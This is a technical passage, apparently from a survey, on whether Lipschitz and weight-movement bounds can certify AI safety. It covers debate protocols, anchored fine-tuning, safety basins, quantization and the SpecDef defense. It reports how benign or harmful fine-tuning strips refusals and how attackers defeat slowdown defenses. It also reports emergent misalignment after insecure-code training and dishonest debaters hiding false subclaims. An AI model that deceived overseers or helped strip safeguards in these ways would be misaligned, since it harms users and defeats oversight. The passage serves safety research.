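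Laidlaw and colleagues do bound the true reward from below. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r across the states and actions that the trusted program visits. Measure each program's gain over the trusted one in standard deviations, and let χ² be the average over the new program's visits of P/Q − 1, where P and Q are how often the new and the trusted program visit the same state and action. Then

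true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 0.9, the true gain is at least 0.375 if χ² = 1. If χ² = 4, the bound is −0.375, so the new program may be worse than the old one. Developers can measure the proxy gain and estimate χ², but estimating the correlation r requires evidence about the true reward.

The post on KL penalties also mentions capping the ratio P(x)/Q(x) as a remedy. If no answer becomes more than k times as likely, the total probability of harmful answers and the expected harm also grow by at most a factor of k. With k = 10, a harm that the original model caused once in a million answers occurs at most once in 100,000. The cap has to apply to whole answers, because a cap of 1.01 on each token would still allow a ratio of about 21,000 for an answer of 1,000 tokens.

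### Covering a region with tests

If developers do know how fast harm can change across the representation, a finite number of tests can bound it everywhere. Let H(z) be the harm that results from internal state z, and suppose that H has Lipschitz bound L. Choose test points such that every state in the region is within ε of at least one of them, and suppose that the harm at every test point is at most τ. For any state z, take the nearest test point p. Then

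H(z) ≤ H(p) + L‖z − p‖ ≤ τ + Lε.

With τ = 0.02, L = 1 and ε = 0.1, the harm is at most 0.12 everywhere in the region, including at untested states.

The difficulty is the number of tests. A set of test points is an ε-net if every point in the region is within ε of at least one of them, and Zhang and colleagues define the covering number as the size of the smallest such set. Suppose the region is a unit cube in d dimensions and distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. With ε = 0.1, each test point covers a cube with sides of 0.2, so five values per coordinate are enough (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9), which gives 5ᵈ tests. No arrangement needs fewer, because each point covers at most 1/5ᵈ of the volume.

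For d = 2, that is 25 tests. For d = 10, it is about 9.8 million, which would take 113 days at one test per second. A language model's internal vectors often have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and for d = 768 the number of tests has 537 digits.

A smaller Lipschitz bound can greatly reduce the number of tests needed. To prove that harm is at most 0.05 in ten dimensions when τ = 0.02, developers need ε = 0.03 if L = 1, which takes about 2 trillion (17¹⁰) tests. If L = 0.5, ε = 0.06 is enough, which takes about 3.5 billion.

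But L here is the maximum rate at which harm changes with the internal state, so it depends on every step between the state and the consequences. Spectral normalization can reduce the network's contribution to L. If a threshold at a later step turns an arbitrarily small change into a large one, L is infinite and the argument fails.

The tests cannot establish L either. In the two-dimensional example, all 25 tests could show zero harm even if the harm is 1 at (0.2, 0.2), which is 0.1 from its nearest test points. This would require a slope of at least 10, but every slope measured between test points would be zero.

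Low-dimensional structure could make the method practical. If harm depends on only two of ten coordinates, 25 tests are enough. The same saving is possible if the states that occur lie close to a low-dimensional surface. If every such state is within η of the surface, and every point on the surface is within ε of a tested state, the bound becomes τ + L(ε + η).

Some evidence of such structure comes from earlier work, cited by Latif and colleagues, that links a model's refusals to a low-dimensional direction in its internal activity. But harm also depends on what the model provides when it does answer.

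Developers would also have to show that the structure holds for every input the system may meet. They normally find the structure by studying ordinary inputs, but an attacker looks for unusual ones. If an attack moves the state a distance of 1 away from the surface, then with L = 1 and ε = 0.1 the bound rises to τ + 1.1. On a scale where the worst harm is 1, a bound that high doesn't exclude any level of harm.

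Random testing avoids the dimension problem by estimating how often requests lead to harm. If developers draw 300 requests at random from actual use and none leads to harm, they can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of such requests do. This holds for a representation of any size. The bound does not cover attacks that were absent from the sample, and at a million requests a day, a 1% rate would still mean 10,000 harmful cases daily.

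### A Lipschitz assumption in AI debate

In a safety method called debate, a Lipschitz assumption applies to a whole decision procedure rather than to a network. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that two AI systems argue about an answer that is too complex for people to check directly. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) study how few judgments people have to make on questions they could settle with a long procedure involving many human judgments.

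One of their examples is a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. The debate works as follows:

1. Debater A carries out the procedure. Wherever it calls for a human judgment, such as whether a study is flawed, A states the probability that a person would say yes, and a random draw with that probability supplies the answer.
2. Debater B checks each step and can stop the debate at one it considers wrong.
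3. Human raters then answer only the disputed question, many times over. A wins if the share of yes answers is close enough to the stated probability.
4. If B never objects, the procedure's final answer stands.

A could cheat by misstating every probability slightly. Raters cannot detect a very small error in any single step, but thousands of such errors could reverse the final answer. To rule this out, Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that the procedure is K-Lipschitz. If the probability of a yes to each possible question changes by at most δ, the probability that the final answer is yes changes by less than Kδ.

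The assumption determines how precisely the raters must measure. To keep the total error small, they have to detect errors proportional to 1/K. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of answers, so the number of human judgments needed grows as K². With the constants in the published protocol, K = 1 requires about 20 million judgments and K = 10 about 2 billion. These constants are meant for the proof rather than for practical use, and the researchers' computer-verified version uses different ones.

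K can grow in proportion to the number of steps in the procedure, T. The protocol saves human effort only if K grows more slowly than √T. Ignoring constants, a procedure with 10,000 steps needs about 100 judgments if K = 10 and about 10,000 if K = 100, as many as there are steps.

The size of K depends on how the procedure combines its judgments. Suppose a contract is acceptable only if all 100 of its clauses pass, and each passes independently with probability 99.9%. The contract then passes 90% of the time. If each probability falls by one percentage point, the contract passes only 33% of the time, so K is at least 57. A procedure that checks one randomly chosen clause has a K of about 1, but it accepts a contract with a single disastrous clause 99% of the time.

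Newhouse and colleagues cite this debate method as a safety protocol that could use input–output bounds. But K measures how strongly the procedure's result depends on human judgments, so spectrally normalizing the debaters' weights would not establish it. The assumption also covers only errors that are small for every question. If people are completely wrong about one kind of question, δ is 1 and the bound is K, which gives no protection when K is 1 or more. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave such errors as an open problem.

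A dishonest debater can also split an easy question into parts so hard that neither debater can find the false one. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) address this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* with a protocol in which one debater, the prover, divides the question into subclaims and the other, the estimator, assigns them probabilities. They call an argument ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. For example, if two thirds of the studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this is 4-stable. A 1% chance of error on each study gives at most a 4% chance that the conclusion is wrong, even if the errors tend to occur together.

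The computation required again rises steeply with the constant ρ. If the argument has d levels of subclaims, an honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, which is 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and d = 5. The estimator's errors must be smaller than this reward for the reward to be a useful training signal. Computation grows with the inverse square of the error, which here is a factor of about 17 million.

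The two protocols fail in different ways when the smoothness assumption is false. In the 2023 protocol, if the true K is larger than the assumed one, undetected small errors can lead to a wrong final answer. In the later protocol, an honest estimator can still win on average against a false argument, even an unstable one, using computation comparable to the prover's. But the later protocol becomes less useful, because it also rejects correct arguments that have no stable form.

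## Does limiting how far or how fast the weights move keep a model safe?

Developers usually train a chatbot in stages, one of which teaches it to refuse harmful requests. The developer or a customer may later fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Fine-tuning can weaken the refusals, so a natural precaution is to limit how far it moves the weights. Developers can enforce this limit exactly, whatever the new examples contain, but whether it also limits harm depends on how much the model's behavior changes for a given change in the weights.

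### From a limit on movement to a limit on the unsafe rate

Latif and colleagues work through this argument for VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model that they wanted to make safer. At each training step they created 30 copies of the model with random changes to the weights, scored the copies' answers for safety and helpfulness, and moved the weights toward the changes that scored best. They added anchored weight decay, which pulls the weights back toward their starting values θ₀ at every step:

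θ(t+1) = θ(t) + αg(t) − αλ(θ(t) − θ₀).

Here g(t) is the direction that the scores favor, α is the step size and λ is the strength of the pull. Let u(t) be the displacement θ(t) − θ₀, and let q = 1 − αλ. Subtracting θ₀ from both sides gives

u(t+1) = q·u(t) + αg(t),

so each step keeps a fraction q of the old displacement and adds a new push. Each push then fades by a factor of q per step, like a disturbance in any contracting process. If no g(t) is longer than Γ and q lies between 0 and 1, then

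‖u(n)‖ ≤ αΓ(1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹) = Γ(1 − qⁿ)/λ.

This geometric sum bounds the weights' distance from their starting point by Γ/λ, however long training runs. Without the pull, the same reasoning gives only a bound of αΓn, which grows with every step.

Latif and colleagues used α = 0.0005 and λ = 10, so q is 0.995. They tested the models saved after 150 steps, when the bound is 0.053Γ with the anchor and 0.075Γ without it. After 3,000 steps, the bounds are 0.1Γ and 1.5Γ. A stronger pull isn't always safer, because if αλ exceeds 2, each pull overshoots the starting point and leaves the weights further from it than before, so they can keep moving away.

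The second half of the argument assumes that the unsafe rate R, here judged on whole responses, has a Lipschitz bound L with respect to the weights. Then

|R(θ(n)) − R(θ₀)| ≤ L‖u(n)‖ ≤ LΓ(1 − qⁿ)/λ.

The algebra is correct, but Latif and colleagues estimated neither L nor Γ, so the formula gives no number for their model. L may not be finite if the chatbot always picks the highest-scoring token, because a tiny change in the scores can switch which token it picks. Even with random sampling, L can be very large.

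The bound also limits improvement as much as deterioration. Anchored training lowered VibeThinker-3B's unsafe rate from 15.4% to 9.9%. Any valid bound must allow this 5.5-percentage-point drop, so it must also allow a rise to 20.9%. Latif and colleagues therefore describe the result as a statement about staying close to the starting model, not a safety certificate.

### What anchoring achieved in practice

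The anchor did seem to help. Without it, the same training produced an unsafe rate of 13.8%, 3.8 percentage points higher than with it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 6.1). Accuracy on 200 mathematics problems was 93.0% before training, 92.5% after training with the anchor and 91.5% after training without it. The evidence comes from one training run per method, and the researchers had already used the test prompts in exploratory runs.

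The reason for the benefit is unclear. The anchor may limit random drift caused by noisy scores. Latif and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model in which each push is a constant useful part plus independent noise. With their settings, however, the anchor reduces the useful movement after 150 steps by about 30% and the typical random movement by about 28%, so the ratio between them hardly changes. Another possibility is that anchoring preserves the internal activity that leads to refusals. Latif and colleagues propose a test of this but did not run it.

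Limiting the change in outputs avoids the unknown constant. If the KL divergence between the new and old models' answers averages at most κ over a set of prompts, the unsafe rate on those prompts changes by at most √(κ/2). For κ = 0.005, that is 5 percentage points. But this bound holds only under the conditions in which the divergence was measured. In a comparison that used a KL penalty, Latif and colleagues computed the penalty while the model had a system prompt telling it to be safe. Ordinary users may not include that prompt, so a small divergence in training doesn't bound the unsafe rate in use.

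Any limit on movement can also prevent useful learning. *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested a penalty on the distance between the new and old weights. The penalty preserved the model's earlier behavior, but at the strength tested, the fine-tuning had no meaningful effect.

### The safety basin

Some experiments suggest that behavior barely changes near the original weights, which would make L small there and the argument useful. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) changed the weights of four open chatbots by increasing amounts in random directions. They gave each altered model 80 harmful requests and counted answers without a refusal phrase as unsafe. The unsafe rate stayed about as low as before up to a certain distance, then rose abruptly. They called the safe region around the original weights a safety basin.

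Small random changes to the weights even helped the model resist some jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals). Four of six published jailbreaks for Llama 2 worked on the original model, but slightly altered models resisted those four much better. These attacks depend on the exact weights. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers could respond by designing prompts against several altered copies at once.

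By contrast, fine-tuning Llama 2 on 100 harmful examples raised its unsafe rate on a set of 520 requests from 0.2% to 95.4%. When the researchers mixed in 100 examples of safe behavior, the rate stayed at 0.2%. They conclude that a model remains safe as long as fine-tuning keeps its weights inside the basin. That is close to true by definition, because the basin is the region where the model remains safe. The basin's width in random directions doesn't show how soon a particular kind of training will move the weights out of it.

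Testing a model with random weight changes can be misleading because the space of possible changes has so many dimensions. Suppose a model has 7 billion weights, and moving them by 0.01 in one particular direction would destroy its refusals. Adding independent random noise with standard deviation 0.003 to every weight moves the model a total distance of about 250. But the movement along any one direction chosen in advance is typically only about 0.003, because the noise is spread across billions of directions. The model could therefore pass thousands of such tests even though a much smaller change in the harmful direction would destroy its refusals.

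Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, measured both cases. For the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, they established with 99% confidence that more than 90% of random directions leave its safety score completely unchanged at a noise level of 0.01 per weight. They then used training to search for the most damaging direction, and all the abilities they measured collapsed at the smallest distance they plotted. Fine-tuning fell between these extremes:

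- Along the direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version, safety held up about as well as along random directions.
- Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, led in a direction where performance fell sooner.
- Ten steps of training on harmful answers led in a direction where safety collapsed quickly, while mathematics, coding and general knowledge held up.

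Other measurements of the basin share this weakness. *AsFT* (2025) formally defines the basin using limited steps in two random directions. *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that its repair method produces a wider basin than rival methods do, but it also measures width along random directions.

### A known Lipschitz constant in the weights

Chen and colleagues also provide something missing from the argument about anchoring, a proven value for L. They apply randomized smoothing to the weights instead of the inputs. Before answering, the system adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight. The expected safety score, on a scale from 0 to 1, then has a Lipschitz bound of

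L = 1/(σ√(2π)),

however sensitive the original model is. For σ = 0.003, L is 133, so moving the weights by 0.001 changes the expected score by at most 0.13.

A sharper formula takes the starting score p into account. After a total movement d, the expected score is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For Qwen2.5-7B, Chen and colleagues established a score of at least 0.9 at σ = 0.003. The guarantee is then as follows:

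| Distance moved by the weights | Guaranteed expected safety score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.001 | 0.83 |
| 0.003 | 0.61 |
| 0.01 | 0.02 |

These distances are very short. Moving each of 7 billion weights by just one millionth adds up to a distance of 0.08, at which the guaranteed score is practically zero. Chen and colleagues call the guarantee loose. It covers only short distances because it has to hold in every direction, including the most damaging one, and noise with σ = 0.003 moves the weights only about 0.003 in any single direction. The guarantee also applies only if whoever runs the fine-tuned model adds the noise.

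The guaranteed distance grows in proportion to the basin's width, so Chen and colleagues propose adding noise during training to widen the basin. A small language model with 127 million parameters trained this way lost less of its earlier abilities during later fine-tuning. They did not measure refusals in that experiment, and they call their exploration preliminary.

### Noise and rounding

Small disturbances to the weights can make a model less safe even without further training. In *Aligned but Fragile*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct after adding noise to its weights and after quantization, which stores numbers at lower precision to save memory. Storing the weights with 4 bits each raised the unsafe rate on a standard set of harmful requests from 10.7% to 21.0%, while average accuracy on general tasks fell only from 67.8% to 65.3%. The strongest noise they tried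 raised the unsafe rate to 16.7%, though it also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. A flat basin on one set of requests therefore doesn't guarantee stable refusals on another set, or under the kinds of change that occur in deployment.

Liu and colleagues tried to make refusals more robust with a short second stage of safety training. At each step, they moved the weights slightly in a random direction and then in the opposite one, and used the difference between the two losses to update the weights. This favors weights that stay safe when changed slightly. With both weights and activations stored at 4 bits, the stage lowered the unsafe rate from 14.7% to 12.3%. Without any disturbance, the rate was about the same after the stage (7.0%) as before it (6.7%).

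### A hundred harmless examples

Fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken refusals. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and gave both models extra safety training, using either 256 examples or about 10,000. All four models had an unsafe rate of 0% on a benchmark of harmful requests. Fine-tuning every weight on 100 ordinary examples from Alpaca then raised the unsafe rate to between 59.6% and 85.7%. Dolly, a second dataset of ordinary instructions, had similar effects.

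General abilities declined much less than refusals did. On a broad knowledge test, the score of the Llama model with the highest unsafe rate fell substantially, from 66.5% to 52.5%, and the corresponding Qwen model's score fell from 74.0% to 70.9%.

Choosing fine-tuning examples carefully usually reduced the damage to safety but never came close to preventing it. Guo and colleagues tested the common explanation that a few unusual examples push the weights directly against the safety training. They used two published methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples that conflicted least with safety, and the Llama models fine-tuned on these still had unsafe rates between 52.7% and 70.6%.

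They propose that fine-tuning leaves the model's recognition of harmful requests intact but disrupts the link between this recognition and the output. They call this link "routing" and look for evidence in the model's weights and internal activity.

The evidence from the weights concerns sharpness, which measures how much a small weight change can affect the output in the worst direction. If the sharpness is s, moving the weights a short distance a in that direction produces a KL divergence of about ½sa². With s = 4, a movement of 0.1 gives 0.02. Guo and colleagues estimated sharpness from how quickly the probability of a given answer changes with the weights. They used refusals for safety and correct answers to science questions for general ability. After the 100 examples, sharpness in one matrix of the final layer rose by a factor of 11.2 for safety and only 1.2 for the science questions.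 In the middle layers, sharpness for safety continued to fall.

The collapse may have caused part of this rise rather than resulted from it. In a simple two-way choice, the logarithm of the probability p of refusing changes at a rate of 1 − p as the refusal score changes. If p falls from 0.99 to 0.5, this rate rises from 0.01 to 0.5, and its square, which determines the sharpness, grows by a factor of 2,500. A model can therefore look sharper on this measure just because it has become less likely to refuse. This alone wouldn't explain why the last layers sharpened while the middle ones became flatter.

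Guo and colleagues examined the models' internal activity with the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to its state after an earlier layer. This shows which word the model would rank highest if it stopped there. In the safe model, words that begin a refusal overtook words that begin a compliant answer in the late layers. In the fine-tuned model, the refusal signal still grew from layer to layer, but the compliance signal rose earlier and stayed higher.

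Guo and colleagues also used activation patching, which copies the internal state at one layer of a model into another model working on the same prompt. Copying the final-layer state of the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of the difference between the two models' preference for refusing. Almost nothing happens after the final layer except the step that turns the state into word scores, so copying that state would transfer nearly all of the preference wherever the damage had occurred. The result therefore gives little support to their conclusion that the final layer causes the change.

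The ease of repair is stronger evidence that much of the safety training survives. Ten safety examples were enough to return the unsafe rate to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 ordinary examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Making each answer begin with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" cut the unsafe rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one Llama model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another, without changing any weights.

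### Restricting the form of the update

Guo and colleagues also compared full fine-tuning with two gentler methods. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weights fixed and adds a trainable correction to each chosen matrix. The correction has low rank, so it can act along only a limited number of directions. ASAM (adaptive sharpness-aware minimization) changes all the weights but favors solutions where the loss is flat. The table shows the unsafe rate in percent after fine-tuning on 100 and on 5,000 Alpaca examples. All four models had an unsafe rate of zero before fine-tuning.

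| Model and number of safety examples | All weights: 100, 5,000 | LoRA: 100, 5,000 | ASAM: 100, 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 256 | 85.7, 74.8 | 24.5, 58.8 | 77.6, 67.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 10,000 | 59.6, 67.6 | 11.0, 31.2 | 42.1, 49.4 |
| Qwen 2.5, 256 | 72.4, 69.4 | 0.1, 21.2 | 18.7, 52.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 10,000 | 67.5, 57.6 | 2.5, 16.7 | 24.5, 34.2 |

LoRA helped a great deal when there was little data, and it preserved general knowledge better. With more data, its protection weakened in every model because the updates had more time to accumulate.

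A low-rank update limits the number of directions in which a weight matrix changes, but not the size or effect of the change. Suppose a layer passes its input on unchanged, and a unit vector v separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding the rank-one matrix −2vvᵀ to the layer's weights reverses the sign of every input's component along v and leaves everything perpendicular to v unchanged. The network could then mistake harmful requests for harmless ones, and the reverse, while keeping its other abilities.

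Research on emergent misalignment shows that a narrow change can have broad effects. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on about 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to programming. The effect largely disappeared when the training prompts asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a class on computer security. Edward Turner and colleagues later produced emergent misalignment with a single rank-one LoRA adapter. Guo and colleagues cite Jeremiah Giordani's possible explanation that narrow fine-tuning breaks safety when it interferes with internal dimensions that different behaviors share.

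### Protecting only the weights that matter

If refusals depended on a small, separate part of the network, developers could freeze that part and let everything else change. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for such a part by copying weights from safety-trained models into matching models without safety training. In one pair, copying the MLP weights, which process each token separately, made the model refuse 19, 17 and 27 of 30 harmful requests on three benchmarks. Copying the attention weights led to only 5, 2 and 10 refusals. Within the MLP weights, layers 8 to 11 were the most useful block in every search, in models with 28 or 32 layers.

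Copying only the last five layers transferred few refusals in this pair and none in the other. That doesn't necessarily contradict Guo and colleagues, who studied where fine-tuning disrupts refusals rather than which weights can introduce them. But it means that protecting only the final layers may not protect all the weights that refusals depend on. The parts also interact, since in five of six searches, copying another block of safety-trained weights at some point reduced the number of refusals. Zong and colleagues used small samples of requests that the safety-trained model refused and the other model complied with.

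A more refined approach protects directions in weight space instead of whole layers. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five open models. The researchers subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its safety-trained version and used the largest directions of the difference as a candidate safety subspace. They then fine-tuned the models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers and kept only the part of each update that lay in the subspace. These updates made the models better at mathematics or more harmful, depending on the training data, than updates confined to random directions did. The subspace seems to contain directions in which any training is especially effective.

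Removing those directions didn't separate the two effects either. When the training set was 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, removing more of the update reduced both harm and mathematical ability. Removing the supposed safety directions reduced ability more than removing random ones did, with no clear gain in safety. These tests rule out simple linear separations in the models studied, but not every way of protecting refusals.

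Limiting weight changes in the directions linked to a concept may not even keep that concept stable. *Confine to the Task, Anchor the Rest* (2026) identifies such directions in a model's internal activity. One training penalty reduced the weight changes for concepts the model was supposed to retain, but did not control how much their activity drifted. A second penalty, applied directly to those concepts, did reduce the drift.

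### Starting from the required behavior

A weight limit supports a safety claim if developers derive it from the behavior they want to preserve. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling (2025) start with a specification, such as a set of inputs on which the model must keep giving acceptable outputs. They then compute a region of weight space in which every model provably meets the specification. If a training step would take the weights outside this region, they move them back to a nearby point inside.

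Suppose a detector flags a request when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive. With weights (0.5, 0.5), a harmful request described by (1, 2) scores 1.5. If each weight can change by at most 0.4, and so stays between 0.1 and 0.9, the score can fall by at most 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.2. It stays at 0.3 or above, so the detector still flags the request. If new training would move the weights to (−0.4, 0.1), where the score is −0.2, the method replaces them with the nearest permitted weights, (0.1, 0.1), where the score is 0.3.

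This guarantee holds whatever data or training algorithm produced the update, and it does not require an estimate of an unknown L. On benchmarks that included fine-tuning large pretrained models, Elmecker-Plakolm and Fasterling report that the method prevented forgetting at least as well as methods without a proof. But the guarantee covers only the specification. The original detector in the example misses a harmful request at (1, −3), which scores −1, and the proof does not correct this error.

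*SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the same idea to reinforcement learning, using a specification that labels actions in particular states as unsafe. It computes the range of possible outputs by passing ranges of values through the network layer by layer. These ranges become looser as networks get deeper, which shrinks the region the method can certify. As with Lipschitz bounds from the product rule, much of the difficulty is in finding a bound tight enough to leave room for useful learning.

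### Slowing harmful training

Once developers publish a model's weights, they can no longer control how far someone else moves them. Some researchers therefore try to slow down harmful fine-tuning. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) base such a defense on the curvature of the loss, which is how quickly its slope changes as the weights move.

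High curvature in one direction can slow learning in all the others. Suppose the loss is ½(ax² + y²), with curvature a in the x direction and 1 in the y direction. Gradient descent is stable only if its step size is below 2/a. With a step size of 1/a, each step multiplies y by 1 − 1/a. Reducing y to a hundredth of its starting value takes 44 steps if a = 10, but about 46,000 if a = 10,000.

Rosati and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on how the layers line up, a large singular value in a weight matrix forces the loss to have large curvature. Their method, SpecDef, does the reverse of spectral normalization by enlarging selected singular values, while keeping the model's outputs the same. A developer applies it once before release, which takes less than 15 seconds for ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model.

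The SpecDef paper distinguishes accidental misuse from deliberate attack. It shows mathematically and in experiments that SpecDef slows training when nobody is trying to defeat the defense, including training with methods that take curvature into account. But it also proves that an attacker with enough knowledge can restore fast training with moderate overhead against a broad class of defenses that control learning speed, including SpecDef. In the paper's tests of nine earlier defenses, a Llama model protected by any one of them regained hazardous biology knowledge within about 100 training steps at one common learning rate.

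Slower training also doesn't change what the model eventually learns, and limiting drift across self-improvement cycles doesn't ensure that the starting behavior was good. SpecDef slows training on any data, including training meant to make the model safer. Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to repair a model after harmless fine-tuning had weakened its refusals. A model protected by SpecDef would probably resist such repairs as well as harmful training.

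## How much accuracy do Lipschitz-bounded networks give up?

Enforcing a Lipschitz bound usually lowers accuracy, for three possible reasons. The network's layers may be unable to represent the right function. Requiring wide margins may force the network to get some hard cases wrong. Or training may fail to find an accurate and robust network even though one exists. Each problem has a different remedy, such as better layers, a smaller required radius or more training data.

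### Functions that norm-limited layers cannot represent

A network with a Lipschitz bound of 1 cannot represent a function steeper than 1. If developers enforce the bound layer by layer, the network may also fail to represent some functions that satisfy it. One example is the absolute value |x|, which has slope −1 to the left of zero and 1 to the right. A value function that penalizes the distance between a patient's blood sugar and a target has this shape.

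An ordinary network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Its first layer turns x into the pair (x, −x), and its second adds the two results. Both layers have spectral norm √2, so spectral normalization divides each of them by √2. The output is then |x|/2, which is half as steep as the Lipschitz bound of 1 allows.

*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) proves that no ReLU network can produce |x| if every layer has spectral norm at most 1. Such layers can preserve or shrink the output's gradient as it passes backward through the network, but they cannot increase it. The gradient of |x| has length 1 everywhere except at zero, so no layer may shrink it. But ReLU blocks the gradient wherever a unit's input is negative. To avoid any loss, every unit that affects the output would have to stay positive. ReLU would then leave its inputs unchanged, so the whole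 network would be linear and could not produce |x|. In experiments, norm-limited ReLU networks did keep most of their units positive, which left them less able to represent nonlinear functions.

Anil and colleagues solve this problem with an activation that sorts numbers instead of cutting them off at zero. Sorting only reorders its inputs, so it preserves the gradient's length. The most common version, MaxMin, sorts pairs. To compute |x|, the first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2), and MaxMin puts the larger number first. The last layer subtracts the second number from the first and divides by √2. For x = −3, the pair is (−2.12, 2.12), sorting gives (2.12, −2.12), and the output is 4.24/√2 = 3. Both layers have a spectral norm of exactly 1.

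The weight matrices must preserve the gradient too. Spectral normalization limits only the largest singular value, so the smaller ones still shrink gradients that point in their directions. Anil and colleagues therefore use orthogonal matrices, whose singular values are all 1. They prove that on a bounded set of inputs, sorting networks can approximate any single-output function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 as closely as desired.

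That proof limits most of the weights using the largest-coordinate distance. When the weights are limited by spectral norm instead, networks with pairwise sorting cannot represent some simple functions. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, give the example of a function with slope −1 between −½ and ½ and slope 1 elsewhere. They propose an activation with this zigzag shape and adjustable corners. Networks with this activation can represent every 1-Lipschitz piecewise linear function of one variable. In tests of certified image classification, it was competitive with MaxMin, so the missing functions may matter little there.

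### Taking the maximum of several warning signs

The limits are more severe when distance means the largest change in any coordinate. To guarantee a bound of 1 in this distance, the absolute values of the weights going into each unit must add up to at most 1. If a unit gives one input a weight of 1 or -1, it must give all its other inputs a weight of 0.

This is a problem for a danger detector that should raise the alarm when any one of several warning signs is strong. Such a detector computes the maximum of the warning scores, so it has to respond fully to whichever score is highest. Zhang and colleagues, who also proved the limits on AND and OR, show that for d scores between 0 and 1, any standard Lipschitz network, whatever its size, is wrong by at least ½ − 1/(2d) on some input. With ten warning signs, the worst-case error is at least 0.45, compared with 0.5 for a network that ignores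 its input and always answers 0.5.

Here too, sorting avoids the problem, because the maximum is the first number in a sorted list. But Zhang and colleagues also prove that networks sorting in pairs need a depth proportional to d to represent some logical functions. They describe another design that needs only two layers, with units that compute distances.

### Residual networks and transformers

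Skip connections offer a way to keep ReLU, although they normally raise a block's bound from A to 1 + A. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, study blocks with a special form that avoids this growth:

x − τWᵀReLU(Wx + b), with τ at most 2/‖W‖²,

where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm of W. The block uses W twice, once in each direction, which ensures that it never stretches the distance between two inputs. With W = −1, b = 0 and τ = 2, the block computes x + 2·ReLU(−x), which is exactly |x|. The product rule would give this block a bound of 3, although its true constant is 1.

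Murari and colleagues prove that networks of these blocks can approximate any function with one output and a Lipschitz constant of 1 on a bounded set of inputs. In their first theorem, the network can have any width and depth, and its first layer has no separate norm limit. Their second theorem covers networks of fixed width in which every layer satisfies a simple norm limit, so developers can train them with standard algorithms.

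Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026) prove a similar theorem for transformers in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*. They replace standard attention with a layer that moves each token a limited step in a direction that depends on the other tokens. For a fixed context, the output changes by at most as much as the token being processed. The output also has a finite Lipschitz constant with respect to the context, with changes in the context measured by the earth mover's distance. These transformers can approximate any single-output function that obeys both limits, regardless of the number of tokens.

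The theorem doesn't yet provide a usable design for a certified chatbot. The permitted step size depends on the range of inputs that each layer can receive, which is hard to estimate in practice. The proof also covers only networks with one output, which is enough for a harm detector that produces a single score but not for a language model that scores thousands of possible next tokens. For non-transformer networks, Murari and colleagues report an extension to several outputs, while Brau and colleagues describe the general case as unknown.

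### Any decision boundary, but not any margin

A classifier can have a small Lipschitz constant without losing any accuracy. Béthune, Boissin and colleagues point out in *Pay attention to your loss* (2021) that dividing every score by L turns a network with Lipschitz constant L into one with constant 1. The highest score remains the highest, so every decision stays the same. The certified radii don't change either.

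They show that a function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can have practically any decision boundary. One such function is the signed distance to the boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. To demonstrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network on images with randomly assigned labels. It reproduced 99.96% of those labels, which it could do only by memorizing the images.

The argument doesn't apply to a value function, which predicts an amount. Dividing all its estimates by 1,000 makes them wrong, even though their order stays the same. A small bound can therefore force errors in estimated values, as in the Pong example, but it forces errors in a classifier's decisions only if the classifier must also have wide margins.

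This example shows how that requirement can reduce accuracy. Suppose 100 requests lie on a line, with 80 harmless ones at 0, 10 harmful ones at 0.2 and another 10 harmful ones at 3. The two detectors below each flag every request above a threshold and score a request by its distance from that threshold, so both have a Lipschitz constant of 1.

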